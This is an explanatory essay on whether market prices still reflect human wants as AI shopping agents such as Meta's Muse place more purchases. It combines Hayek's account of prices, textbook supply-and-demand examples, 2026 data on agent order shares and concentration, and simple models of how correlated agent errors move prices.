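# Do market prices still signal human wants when one AI model makes most purchases?

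## What does a price say about what people want?

A price is what a buyer pays for a good, but economists also treat it as information. Producers cannot observe what their customers want directly, but they can see how much people buy of each product and what they pay for it, and they plan production accordingly. Inferring wants from prices relies on the usually unstated assumption that the person who chooses a product is the person who wants it.

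AI agents weaken that assumption. These are programs, mostly built on large language models, that can search shops, compare products and pay. In a *delegated purchase*, an agent chooses the product and places the order for a person. If millions of people delegate to the same model, producers see those people's demand only through the model's choices. How much harm this could do depends on what prices conveyed before agents did the buying.

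### Hayek and the price of tin

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known account of prices as information in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). His opponents, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, had argued that a well-informed planning board could efficiently direct a whole economy (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*). Hayek granted that if one mind held all the facts about preferences and resources, finding their best use would be a matter of pure logic, but no single mind holds them all. Much of the important knowledge is mundane and short-lived. For example, a shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities are open this week. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a planner, because a statistician has to group together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those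 differences.

So the person on the spot should decide, but that person still needs to know something about everyone else. Hayek's example was tin. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or one source of it disappears, there is less for the existing users and the price rises. They use less, and some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. The adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone knows what set it off. Hayek thought it very significant that the cause makes no difference to the users. They only need to know how much harder tin has become to get compared with other things, and the price conveys that "by a kind of symbol". He compared producers to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

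In April 2023, the authorities of a militia-run enclave in Myanmar announced that they would suspend work at Man Maw, the mine that then supplied most of China's tin ore imports. Crisis Group's *The Mine that Moves the Market* reports that the London tin price immediately jumped by more than 10 per cent. The official reason for the suspension was an audit, but Crisis Group's interviews suggest that the real causes were dynastic politics within the militia and quarrels over the mine's revenue. A solder manufacturer on another continent could respond to the higher price by using less tin without knowing any of this.

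### The marginal buyer

Behind the movement of the dial is *willingness to pay*, the most a person would give up for a good, in money. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a market for second-hand course books. Line up the students who want a copy, keenest first. Willingness to pay falls by 50 cents with each place in the line, from about $20 at the front to $10 for the 20th student and nothing for the 40th. That line is the demand curve: for any price, it shows how many students would buy. Now line up the owners, starting with whoever would accept least. The first wants $2.25 and each one after that wants 25 cents more, which gives the supply curve. With Q for the number of books and P for the price:

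- demand: P = 20 − Q/2
- supply: P = 2 + Q/4

The two lines cross at 24 books and $8. At $10 there would be 32 sellers for 20 buyers, and some sellers would cut their price. At $5 there would be 30 buyers for 12 books, and sellers would notice that they could charge more.

The 24th student is the *marginal buyer*, who values the book at exactly $8 and would not buy it at $8.01. The next student in line would pay $7.50, but the next owner wants $8.25, so trade stops there. The price therefore measures how much the book is worth to the marginal buyer, not to the student at the front, who would have paid nearly $20. If that student became desperate enough to pay $100, the price would stay at $8. Similarly, a mistake about what somebody wants moves the price only if it changes whether they buy.

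### Two goods, one ratio

We can learn more about what people want by comparing two prices than by looking at one. Macmillan's *Implications of Utility Maximization*, a section of a university textbook, describes Jack, who loves chewing gum, and Meg, who prefers music downloads. In a made-up numerical version, gum costs $1 a pack, a download costs $2, and each of them has $20 to spend. From g packs and d downloads, Jack gets satisfaction of 9 ln g + ln d, and Meg gets ln g + 9 ln d. The logarithms mean that each further pack or download adds less satisfaction than the last.

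The *marginal rate of substitution* is the number of packs a buyer would give up for one more download. It equals the extra satisfaction from a download divided by the extra satisfaction from a pack, which is g/9d for Jack and 9g/d for Meg. Both start with 12 packs and 4 downloads. Jack would give up only a third of a pack for another download, but at the shop's prices he can get two packs for each download he gives up. He therefore swaps downloads for packs, more than once, while Meg swaps packs for downloads.

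| Jack's basket | Packs Jack would give up for one more download | Meg's basket | Packs Meg would give up for one more download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 packs, 4 downloads | 0.33 | 12 packs, 4 downloads | 27 |
| 14 packs, 3 downloads | 0.52 | 10 packs, 5 downloads | 18 |
| 16 packs, 2 downloads | 0.89 | 8 packs, 6 downloads | 12 |
| 18 packs, 1 download | **2** | 6 packs, 7 downloads | 7.7 |
| | | 4 packs, 8 downloads | 4.5 |
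| | | 2 packs, 9 downloads | **2** |

Both shoppers stop at 2, the ratio of the prices, because at any other figure one more small swap would leave them better off. Every shopper faces the same two prices, so everyone who buys both goods ends up with the same trade-off at the margin, whatever their tastes.

This is why relative prices are useful to producers. Someone who has never met Jack or Meg can tell from the prices that one more download is worth about two more packs of gum to either of them. If the resources that go into one download could make three packs instead, a producer can profit by making more gum.

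However, the ratio doesn't show that Jack and Meg want very different things. That difference shows up only in the quantities they buy, 18 packs and 2 packs. The rule also covers only people who buy some of each good. A person who never buys gum shows only that a pack is worth less to them than a dollar.

### What prices left out before AI

Prices were an imperfect measure of human wants even before AI agents, because willingness to pay depends on means as well as desire. If Jack has $200 instead of $20 and his tastes stay the same, he buys 180 packs of gum, and his fondness for gum has ten times as much weight in the market. Means affect sellers too. CORE Econ notes that poorer students may accept less for a book because they need the money for other books, which doesn't show that they value it less.

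Prices also leave out the wants of people who are neither buyer nor seller. If a factory pollutes a river, the anglers downstream have no part in the sale, so the product's price omits the harm to them and is too low. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* states that markets allocate resources efficiently only if prices reflect the costs and benefits to society as a whole.

Prices can also reflect buyers' mistakes and other people's efforts to encourage them. Online platforms make money by ranking products and placing advertisements, both of which *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) counts among their classical levers. CORE Econ's *A note to instructors* describes people as cognitively limited and gives the example of present bias, the habit of giving too much weight to the immediate. By contrast, Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, measured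 how far the choices of 38 consumers strayed from those of a perfectly consistent maximizer and found them "very close to optimizing behavior". These findings can be reconciled because Varian's test measures whether a person's choices are consistent with one another, so somebody who reliably overpays for a heavily advertised brand can pass it.

We should therefore compare an AI agent with a fallible human shopper. The *price–preference divergence* is the gap between the prices and quantities we observe and those that would arise if people's own wants drove demand. In the market for course books, those wants would lead to a price of $8 and sales of 24 books. Suppose that clever marketing leads every student to overvalue the book by $1.50. The demand curve shifts up, and the market settles at $8.50 and 26 books, so the divergence is 50 cents and two books even without AI. Now suppose an agent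 buys for all the students. If it overvalues the book by $3, the price rises to $9 and sales to 28, and the last buyer gets a book worth $6 to them from an owner who valued it at $9. If it overvalues the book by only 75 cents, the price is $8.25, which is closer to $8 than when the students bought for themselves, so an agent that misjudges every student can still make the price a better signal of what they want.

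In a real market, unfortunately, nobody can see the $8.

### Tastes and the value of an asset

Tin's price is harder to interpret than Hayek's example suggests. It reached a record in January 2026, which Crisis Group links to demand from the boom in AI data centres, whose servers need solder. The International Tin Association, the industry's own body, gave a different explanation that month. It said supply disruptions had hardly changed in three months, while investor activity had grown, particularly in China. Mining Weekly's *Speculators push illiquid tin to records, ignoring fundamentals* reported that the price had risen 55 per cent in three months while visible stocks grew. Later in the year, Andy Home's Reuters column *Tin re-balances but investors are still betting on scarcity* found the price still near its peak, although London stocks had risen by 60 per cent since January and analysts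 expected consumption to fall slightly.

The Tin Association has the better explanation of the timing. Data centres may still have contributed, since investors can bet on demand that has not arrived yet, and Home thinks they were doing roughly that. But this is a problem for the idea that users need not care why the price has moved. A solder manufacturer economizes on tin whether or not the investors are right about future scarcity, but the tin it saves will be useful later only if they are right.

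An investor who buys tin to resell it is acting on an estimate of its future price, not a taste for tin. That price will be the same for everyone who holds the metal. Asset prices mostly reflect estimates like this, where people disagree about a single right answer that events eventually reveal. Averaging many independent estimates can therefore bring you closer to the truth. Tastes have no common answer, so Jack isn't mistaken when he disagrees with Meg, and averaging their preferences produces a basket that neither of them wants.

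*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), a theoretical model of shopping through agents, separates a product's quality from its fit with a particular buyer. Most things in shops involve both. Earlier customers can help predict whether a pair of headphones will break within a year, because the answer is much the same for everybody, but whether the headphones pinch depends on the buyer's ears. Much of the evidence on herding and automated trading comes from financial markets and concerns asset values, so it should apply more readily to quality than to fit.

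### When somebody else does the choosing

According to the textbook by Pindyck, a shopper's choice between two goods that cost about the same reveals which of them the shopper prefers. When somebody else makes the choice, we can infer only what the chooser thinks the consumer prefers.

Economists have studied how much value is lost when people buy things for one another. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, surveyed Yale undergraduates about their holiday presents and estimated that gift-giving destroys between a tenth and a third of the gifts' value. The American Economic Association, summarizing that work, reports that recipients got an average of 83.9 cents of value for each dollar spent. Friends, parents and partners chose better than aunts, uncles and grandparents. Economists dispute the size of the loss and whether there is one at all. Bruegel, a think tank, describes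 a larger survey by Solnik and Hemenway in which more than half of respondents valued the gift above its retail price, and a study by List and Shogren that also found a net gain. Some of that gain may come from the pleasure of receiving a present, which a delegated purchase does not offer. For understanding AI agents, the ranking of givers is probably more useful than the average, because it suggests that choosing well depends on knowing the recipient.

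Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is turning the local knowledge Hayek wrote about into data that can be sent elsewhere. A distant retailer can now learn from its sales records which customer always buys peppermint ice cream, something a local shopkeeper used to know. This weakens Hayek's case, but sales records are about past wants. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out that browsing histories and earlier purchases give some information about willingness to pay but never the exact amount, and that an instruction to buy headphones, with no further detail, doesn't give an agent enough information to shop intelligently. A customer who has just lost a job or stopped liking peppermint has to tell the agent or wait until the records reflect the change.

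*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of damage an agent can do when it misjudges what its user wants. It can leave the user worse off, and it can also distort market prices. Suppose that Jack would buy 18 packs of gum and Meg 2, and that they would buy 10 downloads between them. If one agent shops for both and can't tell them apart, it might give each 10 packs and 5 downloads. Both are worse off, but total demand and prices are unchanged. Hadfield and Koh liken this kind of loss to an ordinary human mistake. If the agent also favors gum, it might buy each of them 12 packs and 4 downloads, which raises demand for gum by a fifth and cuts demand for downloads by a fifth. If this happens across a whole population, prices move too. Hadfield and Koh rule out this distortion only where each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average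 zero. Gum makers would then expand to meet demand that came from the agent, even though Jack still wants 6 more packs and Meg has 10 too many.

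## How much do AI agents buy today, and which ones?

From Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026, AI agents made fewer than one in a hundred US purchases, and one agent, Meta's Muse, probably placed about half of those. Agent buying is therefore already concentrated, but the *delegated share* (s), the fraction of a market's purchases that people delegate, is still tiny compared with the gum example, where one agent shopped for everybody.

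### Orders, influence and referrals

Much bigger numbers circulate, mostly because they measure something else. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a company that sells fraud prevention to online shops, distinguishes three measures. An agent-placed order is one the agent completed itself. AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part. AI-referred traffic is shoppers who clicked through to a shop from an AI assistant.

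On Black Friday 2025, AI influenced many purchases, but agents placed almost no orders themselves. Reuters' *AI helps drive record $11.8 billion in Black Friday online spending* (2025) cites Adobe as saying that AI-driven traffic to US retail sites had grown by 805 per cent in a year, and Salesforce as saying that AI and agents had driven $14.2 billion of sales worldwide, including $3 billion in the US. Adobe put all US online spending that day at $11.8 billion, so a rough combination of the two companies' data suggests that AI influenced about a quarter of it. For the whole holiday season, Salesforce put the total influenced by AI and agents at $262 billion (*AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend*). In the corresponding week of 2026, agents placed 197 times as many orders on Forter's network, but their share was still very small.

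Visits to US shops from links in AI tools more than doubled in the year to November 2026, according to Adobe figures in GeekRadar's *Visits from AI tools to US shops more than doubled* (2026). But an analysis by the consultancy Bain, cited in Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026), puts AI assistants at less than 1 per cent of retailers' web traffic.

Some companies count visits by the agents themselves. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity firm Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise in 45 days. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the retail platform commercetools recorded a fourfold rise in a month. But we can't infer purchases from visits, because an agent might look at twenty shops and order from only one, or from none.

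### The arrival of Muse

In June 2026 an executive at the payments company Adyen described agentic commerce as barely above zero, according to PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026). Meta introduced Muse, a personal agent that can shop, in September. Forter first detected Muse in the week of 21 September, when agent orders were already up 229 per cent on a month earlier. By the end of November, agent orders were 16 times their level in the first week of September.

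| Agent | Share of agent orders, 23–29 Nov | Share of agent orders, 1 Sep–29 Nov | Average order, 1 Sep–29 Nov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | 47% | $229 |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | 15% | $283 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | $238 |
| Instinct | 6% | 8% | $230 |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | 3% | $235 |
| Google | 2% | 2% | $116 |

The way agents check out shows that most of the growth came from new agents rather than from people already buying through ChatGPT. ChatGPT and Google buy through commerce protocols, in which the shop gives the agent a checkout designed for software. Muse, Grok, Instinct and ChatGPT Agent use the shop's ordinary web pages, filling in forms as a person would. Ordinary pages handled 15 per cent of agent orders in the week of 7 September and 80 per cent in the week of 23 November. If we apply those shares to the sixteenfold rise, orders through protocols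 roughly quadrupled while orders through ordinary pages grew about 85-fold.

Payment data fit this account. About 200 agents, including Muse, Grok and Instinct, had paid through Link, a digital wallet run by Stripe, another payments company, by October, according to Konrad (2026), in *Data*. Spending by agents through Link reached 115 times its level on 1 September, an annual rate of over $1 billion, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). That is far more than sixteenfold, but it excludes ChatGPT, the large agent that was already established in September, because OpenAI did not yet use Link for agent purchases. Many of the users were only trying it out. Of those who bought through an agent over the holiday weekend, 41 per cent had never done so before. Of all first-time buyers, 56 per cent made a second purchase.

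Agents also place larger orders than people do. In Forter's data for the season, agent orders averaged $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Travel accounts for only some of the difference. Over the 90 days, agent orders averaged $509 for travel, but they also averaged $249 for physical goods. A few very expensive orders also raise the average, and nearly three quarters of agent orders were for less than $200.

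Forter's figures are the most detailed available, but they cover only orders at its own merchants, and the company sells a service that becomes more valuable as agent orders become more common. Agents that use ordinary pages look much like human shoppers, so Forter may count some of them as people (the monitoring section returns to agent identification). The figures can also overstate how much agents decide, because Forter has data on the order but not on the conversation before it, and so can't tell whether the agent chose the product. Someone who tells Muse to buy a specific television, for example, has already made the choice themselves.

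### The share of all purchases

Ndidi Oteh, who runs the marketing consultancy Accenture Song, said in December that agents had made fewer than 1 per cent of US purchases over the Black Friday weekend. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares that figure with data from two companies. Accertify, a fraud-prevention firm, found agent orders at 55 per cent of the online retailers in its Black Friday sample, but these orders made up well under 1 per cent of purchases. Adyen said agents accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of what it processed. It handled $49 billion over the weekend (Adyen, 2026), so if the 0.5 per cent is a share of value, agents spent less than $245 million through it. Adyen's total includes contactless payments, which people mostly make in physical shops, so agents' share of online purchases alone would be higher.

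*美国黑五消费*, a Chinese commentary by 25号观察 (2026), gives a more exact estimate of agents' share, at 0.4 per cent of online transactions and 0.2 per cent of their value. Its published summary credits Forter, which is hard to believe because these figures would make agents' orders about half the usual size, whereas Forter found them more than twice the size of direct purchases. With Forter's averages, 0.4 per cent of orders would make up about 0.9 per cent of value. Accertify is a likelier source, since the commentary also reports that over half of retailers have now had AI customers, which matches Accertify's 55 per cent. The 0.4 per cent therefore probably describes Accertify's sample of online retailers.

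*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives the lowest estimate, one order in 6,150, or 0.016 per cent. That is about a twenty-fifth of the 0.4 per cent estimate. Only these two estimates conflict, because "less than 1 per cent" is compatible with both. The headline gives the ratio but not its source. Comparing purchases by only some agents with the whole market could produce such a low number. For example, Link's annual rate of $1 billion is about $2.7 million a day, and US online sales on Black Friday were $13.1 billion, so agents using Link accounted for roughly one dollar in 4,800. Manic's ratio may have a similar basis, but this is a guess.

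Based on these figures, AI agents seem to place a few tenths of a per cent of online orders, but the true share could be much lower. If agents place 0.4 per cent of online orders and Muse places 53 per cent of those, Muse places about one online order in 470. With Manic's ratio, it would be one in 11,600.

These are averages over everything people buy, but prices form in separate markets. In the week to 30 November, travel made up 33 per cent of agents' spending through Link, and furniture, electronics and appliances made up 30 per cent of their retail spending. Agents' share of flight or laptop purchases could therefore be well above the average, and their share of most grocery purchases must be close to zero.

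### How concentrated is agent buying?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. It is the probability that two orders picked at random came from the same agent. For the week of 23–29 November:

0.53² + 0.19² + 0.18² + 0.06² + 0.02² + 0.02² ≈ 0.35

The inverse, 1/0.35, is about 2.8, so agent orders were as concentrated as if they were split equally among 2.8 agents. Over the full 90 days the index was 0.31, equivalent to 3.2 equal agents, so concentration rose as Muse grew. Counting OpenAI's two agents as one hardly changes the result.

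However, this calculation counts brands, not models. Building a shopping agent costs far less than training a large language model, so many of the 200 agents on Link probably rent a model from one of a few developers. If Instinct ran on the same model as Muse, the index would rise to 0.42, or 2.4 equal agents. It would fall if Muse sent different requests to different models. The effect on prices depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Even separately trained models may do so, as later evidence on how models choose products will show.

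### When the person still clicks "buy"

Far more people take shopping advice from AI than let it place the order. More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose, according to Manic. Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. Wahba reports that 54 per cent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 per cent trust it to handle transactions. In Accenture's survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, 74 per cent said they would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, but only 9 per cent were open to fully autonomous shopping.

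Consumers' caution about letting AI agents buy for them is reasonable. When Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, only 57 per cent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Usually, AI handles the first step of shopping and consumers "keep the buy button" (PYMNTS, *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping*, 2026).

Even when shoppers press the buy button themselves, their choices may not be independent. GeekRadar describes a shopper who spends half an hour asking a chatbot which monitor fits a shallow desk. Suppose 60 monitors would fit, but the chatbot names the same 3 to everyone who asks. Shoppers with different tastes still make a real choice among those 3, and they buy different ones. But the makers of the other 57 lose all of these customers, including those who would have liked one of the 57 best, and the sales figures look the same as if no one had been interested.

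We can put rough numbers on this. Let *a* be the fraction of people placing their own orders who ask an AI first, and *f* the fraction of those who buy its top suggestion when they would otherwise have bought something else. The AI then determines this share of purchases:

s + (1 − s) × a × f

If *s* is 0.4 per cent, *a* is 50 per cent and *f* is only 10 per cent, the result is 5.4 per cent, over 13 times the delegated share. The surveys give some idea of *a*, but the result depends just as much on *f*, and asking people whether they use AI doesn't measure *f*.

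In September 2026, visitors referred to US retail sites by AI were 90 per cent more likely to buy than other visitors, according to Adobe data reported in *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026). The AI may have persuaded them, or people who ask for a recommendation may already be close to buying. These visitors also spent 73 per cent more time on the site and viewed 25 per cent more pages per visit, which suggests that many were still comparing products and that *f* is well below 1.

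AI users may also have more influence on markets than their share of shoppers, because people who spend more have more influence. *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a survey in which shoppers who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46 per cent more than average.

### Forecasts

Oteh expects agents to make about 10 per cent of purchases around Cyber Monday 2027. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projects that "AI-driven commerce" will grow from roughly 3 per cent of US online sales in 2026 to 15 per cent by 2030. The 3 per cent is already several times what agents were buying, so EMARKETER's category presumably includes sales in which AI only advised. Oteh's forecast is therefore much bolder, because agents alone would reach two thirds of EMARKETER's 2030 figure within a year.

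The autumn's growth is a poor guide to which forecast is right. If agents' share of orders kept rising sixteenfold every 90 days, it would go from 0.4 per cent to over 6 per cent by the end of February and past 100 per cent by the end of May. The growth also came partly from Muse's launch and the holidays, whose effects won't continue. Oteh's 10 per cent would need a 25-fold rise in a year. That is possible after such an autumn but shouldn't be the default expectation, especially since it comes from a consultancy that advises companies on AI.

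Forecasters also disagree about which purchases people will delegate to agents. Oteh thinks travel will come first, followed by things people buy without much thought, such as paper towels. 25号观察 argues that buying paper towels already takes only a minute, so agents will be most useful for expensive and complicated purchases like computers and foreign trips. Order sizes so far support the second view, although a quarter of agent orders on Forter's network were for less than $50.

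If agents placed 15 per cent of all orders and Muse kept its 53 per cent share of agent orders, Muse would place 8 per cent of all orders. An agent with that share would make most purchases only if people delegated about 94 per cent or more of their purchases to agents.

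## When do buyers' errors cancel, and when do they move prices?

A *preference error* is the difference between what an agent buys for a person and what that person would choose if well informed. Hadfield and Koh claim that prices stay tied to wants if buyers are small and these errors are independent and average zero, but they don't derive this. A small example is enough to derive it and also shows how far prices move when the conditions fail.

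### A market of mistaken agents

Suppose that at a price of p dollars the average buyer wants 100 − p units of a good, and sellers offer 10 + 2p units per buyer. Supply equals demand at a price of $30, and the average buyer gets 70 units.

Now people delegate a share *s* of their purchases, and each agent orders somewhat more or less than its user would have chosen. Let ē be the average of these errors, in units of the good. Average demand becomes 100 − p + sē, and the market clears at:

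p = 30 + sē/3

We divide by 3 because both buyers and sellers adjust. When the price rises by a dollar, buyers want one fewer unit and sellers offer two more, so each extra dollar offsets three units of mistaken demand.

Individual errors therefore affect the price only through their average. Suppose each agent's error has a standard deviation (σ) of 10 units, a seventh of what the average buyer wants. If a million agents make independent errors with a mean of zero, the average error has a standard deviation of 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 units. When agents make every purchase, the price has a standard deviation of 0.003, a third of a cent. The price is almost exactly right even though many users get ten units too many or too few.

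The condition that buyers be small matters because a large buyer's error has a large weight in the average. If one buyer makes a fifth of all purchases and its orders are off by 10 per cent, total demand is off by about 2 per cent, and no number of careful households will offset that. Households are small enough to meet the condition in almost any market.

In the early 1970s, economists began to study random economies, in which chance partly determines what each person wants. *Thermodynamic Formalism* (2026) credits the seminal work on their average behavior to Bhattacharya and Majumdar. Nummelin (2000), in *On the existence and convergence of price equilibria for random economies*, proved that under certain conditions prices converge to those of an "expectation economy", which replaces the random demands with their averages. When AI agents do the buying, prices under those conditions converge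 to the ones the agents' average orders would produce, so they reflect people's wants only if the average orders do.

### When errors move together

The *error correlation* (ρ) is 0 if two buyers' preference errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. To find the variance of the average error, start with the sum of all n errors. Its variance contains σ² once for each buyer and ρσ² once for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of buyers. Dividing by n² gives:

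variance of ē = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

More buyers shrink the second term but not the first. Another way to express this is the *effective number of independent buyers*, which is how many independent buyers would average out errors as well as n correlated ones do:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a million buyers, σ = 10 and every purchase delegated, the results are:

| Error correlation (ρ) | Effective number of independent buyers | Standard deviation of the price |
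|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | $0.003 |
| 0.0001 | 9,901 | $0.033 |
| 0.01 | 100 | $0.33 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | $2.11 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | $2.79 |
| 1 | 1 | $3.33 |

The typical price error grows fastest when correlations are low. A correlation of 0.0001, which nobody would notice when comparing two shoppers, makes the error ten times larger than no correlation would. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.7 adds only about a third. So we don't need very precise measurements of ρ for AI models, which the next section covers, to know whether their errors would cancel.

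Errors shared only within small groups still mostly cancel. *Equilibrium prices in a random exchange economy with dependent agents* (Rotar and Majumdar, 2000) describes connections between people as "dependency neighborhoods". A person's neighborhood is roughly the set of others whose random tastes are related to their own. Suppose that our million buyers form groups of 50, and everyone in a group makes the same error because they all follow the same product reviewer. There are still 20,000 independent groups, and the price has a standard deviation of only 2.4 cents. If everybody uses the same model, the whole market becomes one neighborhood, and the errors they share through the model don't cancel.

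At today's delegated share, even highly correlated errors would hardly move the price. If s is 0.004, the rough estimate for online orders in the previous section, and ρ is 0.7, the price has a standard deviation of 1.1 cents. If s reached Oteh's forecast of 10 per cent, the standard deviation would be 28 cents, just under 1 per cent of the price. For now, the advice people take from chatbots before placing their own orders may matter more. In the earlier example, AI determined 5.4 per cent of purchases once we counted such advice, which gives a standard deviation of about 15 cents with the same σ and ρ.

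### Shared bias

So far the errors have averaged zero. A *shared bias* is the average preference error across all delegated purchases. If agents order 6 units too many on average and people delegate everything, the price settles around $32 and the average buyer gets 74 units, whether or not the agents' remaining errors are independent. Adding buyers doesn't correct the price. If the remaining errors are independent, going from a hundred buyers to a million only reduces the standard deviation around $32 from 33 cents to a third of a cent.

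In a single market at a single moment, correlated errors can't be distinguished from shared bias. If a model misreads this year's rice harvest and buys too much rice for all its users, producers see the same extra demand as they would if the model always overbought rice. Across many goods, correlated errors that average zero make some prices too high and others too low, and the next version of the model may reverse them, whereas shared bias keeps pushing prices in the same direction across goods and versions.

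Budgets make some bias in individual markets hard to avoid. An agent that spends too much of a fixed budget on gum has to spend too little on something else. Its errors in dollars then add up to zero across all goods, but that doesn't correct the price of gum. Prices stay right only if errors average zero in each market.

Hadfield and Koh mention that AI agents might systematically favor certain marketplaces, or that a third party might manipulate the agents' choices. Either would skew many users' purchases in the same direction, so the errors would not cancel.

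The formula also assumes that people who shop for themselves make no errors. If their average error is h, the price is off by [sē + (1 − s)h]/3. As with the course books, delegation can make the price more accurate if agents are less biased than people, even if the agents' errors are far more correlated.

### Errors in choosing between products

In the example, an error was a few extra units, but an agent often has to choose one product over another. Economists commonly model such choices with random utility, which *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies to AI agents. The chooser takes the product with the highest utility, U = V + ε, where V is systematic and ε is random. With one common assumption about the distribution of ε, this becomes the logit model, which *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) uses to simulate AI shoppers.

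Suppose that everybody prefers product A to product B by one unit of value, and the two cost the same. Left to themselves, all the buyers would choose A. Their agents compare the products with an independent error that averages zero and follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. An agent picks B whenever its error favors B by more than one unit, which has a probability of:

1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27

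So B gets 27 per cent of sales although nobody wants it. With a million buyers, that would be 269,000 sales, give or take a few hundred. More buyers make B's share more predictable but no smaller.

The errors don't cancel because only errors in B's favor change what an agent buys. An agent that was already going to buy A still buys it after an error in A's favor. If half of the buyers preferred A by one unit and the other half preferred B by one unit, the mistakes would cancel in the totals. Each product would get its correct half of the sales, although 27 per cent of buyers would get the wrong product. Independent errors therefore tend to pull sales toward an even split, which helps unpopular products at the expense of popular ones.

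The same reasoning applies to whether a person buys at all. In the earlier market for course books, 24 students bought at $8. If an agent shops for each student and a coin toss decides whether it overvalues or undervalues the book by $2, average demand at $8 is still 24. On average, the errors add two of the four students who were willing to pay between $6 and $8, and remove two of the four who were willing to pay between $8 and $9.50. The errors cancel because as many students valued the book just below the price as just above it.

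But suppose that the agent can't tell the 40 students apart and assumes each would pay the average, $9.75. Its errors average zero, but the price rises from $8 to $9.75 and 31 books are sold instead of 24. The agent undervalues the book for the keenest students, most of whom buy anyway, and overvalues it for the least keen, some of whom now buy a book they hardly want. Errors that average zero leave the price unchanged only if they are unrelated to what each person wants and there are as many people on one side of the decision to buy as on the other.

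This may be a realistic problem. Reusens and colleagues point out that if everyone in a market used an agent, the demand curve would consist of the agents' willingness to pay. They expect agents' willingness to pay to vary less than people's, because language models tend to reproduce average patterns from training data that largely overlap. They offer this as a hypothesis with some early support. Agents that know their users well could avoid this loss of variation.

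### Price or quantity?

If producers can easily make more of a good, mistaken demand mostly changes how much they make. In our example, let sellers offer d more units per buyer for each extra dollar. An average error of ē then moves the price by sē/(1 + d) and the quantity by d times as much. With full delegation and agents that order 6 units too many on average:

| How supply responds | Change in price | Change in units per buyer |
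|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply | +$6.00 | 0 |
| 2 more units per dollar | +$2.00 | +4 |
| 20 more units per dollar | +$0.29 | +5.7 |
| Unlimited supply at $30 | 0 | +6 |

In the last row, the price stays at the cost of production, so nothing looks wrong, but producers are using labor and materials to make 6 units per buyer that nobody would have chosen. Much of what people buy online is probably closer to this row than to the first, at least over a year or two, because factories can make more phone cases or headphones at roughly the same cost per unit. Concert tickets and beachfront hotel rooms are closer to the first.

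Mistaken demand can also determine which products survive. Suppose 15,000 people a year would choose a small company's monitor, and the company needs 10,000 sales a year to stay in business. If agents divert 6,000 of those customers to a rival, the company closes, and the other 9,000 lose the product too. This can happen without any change in monitor prices, and once the product is gone, people can no longer show that they want it by buying it.

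At the other extreme, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which supply was fixed each day. Fifty shippers, each controlled by a commercial language model, chose among twenty carriers every day for thirty days. On the first day, up to 76 per cent of requests went to the same carrier, more than it could carry. Its price rose quickly, because a carrier facing three times the demand it could serve raised its price by 20 per cent a day, up to a ceiling. Price-sensitive agents then tried cheap newcomers that had no customer ratings, and demand spread out.

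So a high price can undo some of the crowding that caused it, if the agents take prices into account. But crowding isn't necessarily an error. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the language models with a simple formula that scored every carrier the same way, the formula also concentrated demand strongly. Part of the problem was that the agents didn't know how busy the carriers were. Showing them each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, the value they got beyond what they paid.

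### When a seller can set the price

In the market with linear supply, no seller is large enough to set its own price. A seller with market power charges what it expects buyers to accept, so replacing people with agents can change prices even if the agents never make a mistake. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), human shoppers pay too much attention to whatever stands out, and an AI agent corrects this. Depending on the market, the prices of the two products on the platform may both fall, both rise, or move in opposite directions. People who keep buying a product whose price has risen can be worse off, even though their agent serves them faithfully. A price change after agents arrive is therefore weak evidence that the agents are making errors.

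Fewer errors also don't guarantee a better deal. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated two sellers that could make their prices hard to compare. AI buyers with a calculator picked a best offer 84 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for AI buyers that saw verified total prices. But when the sellers could respond, consumers did better with verified totals, even in the equilibrium that was worst for consumers. This ranking is fragile, because the difference ranged from negative to positive when Ning resampled the scenarios and solved for the equilibria again.

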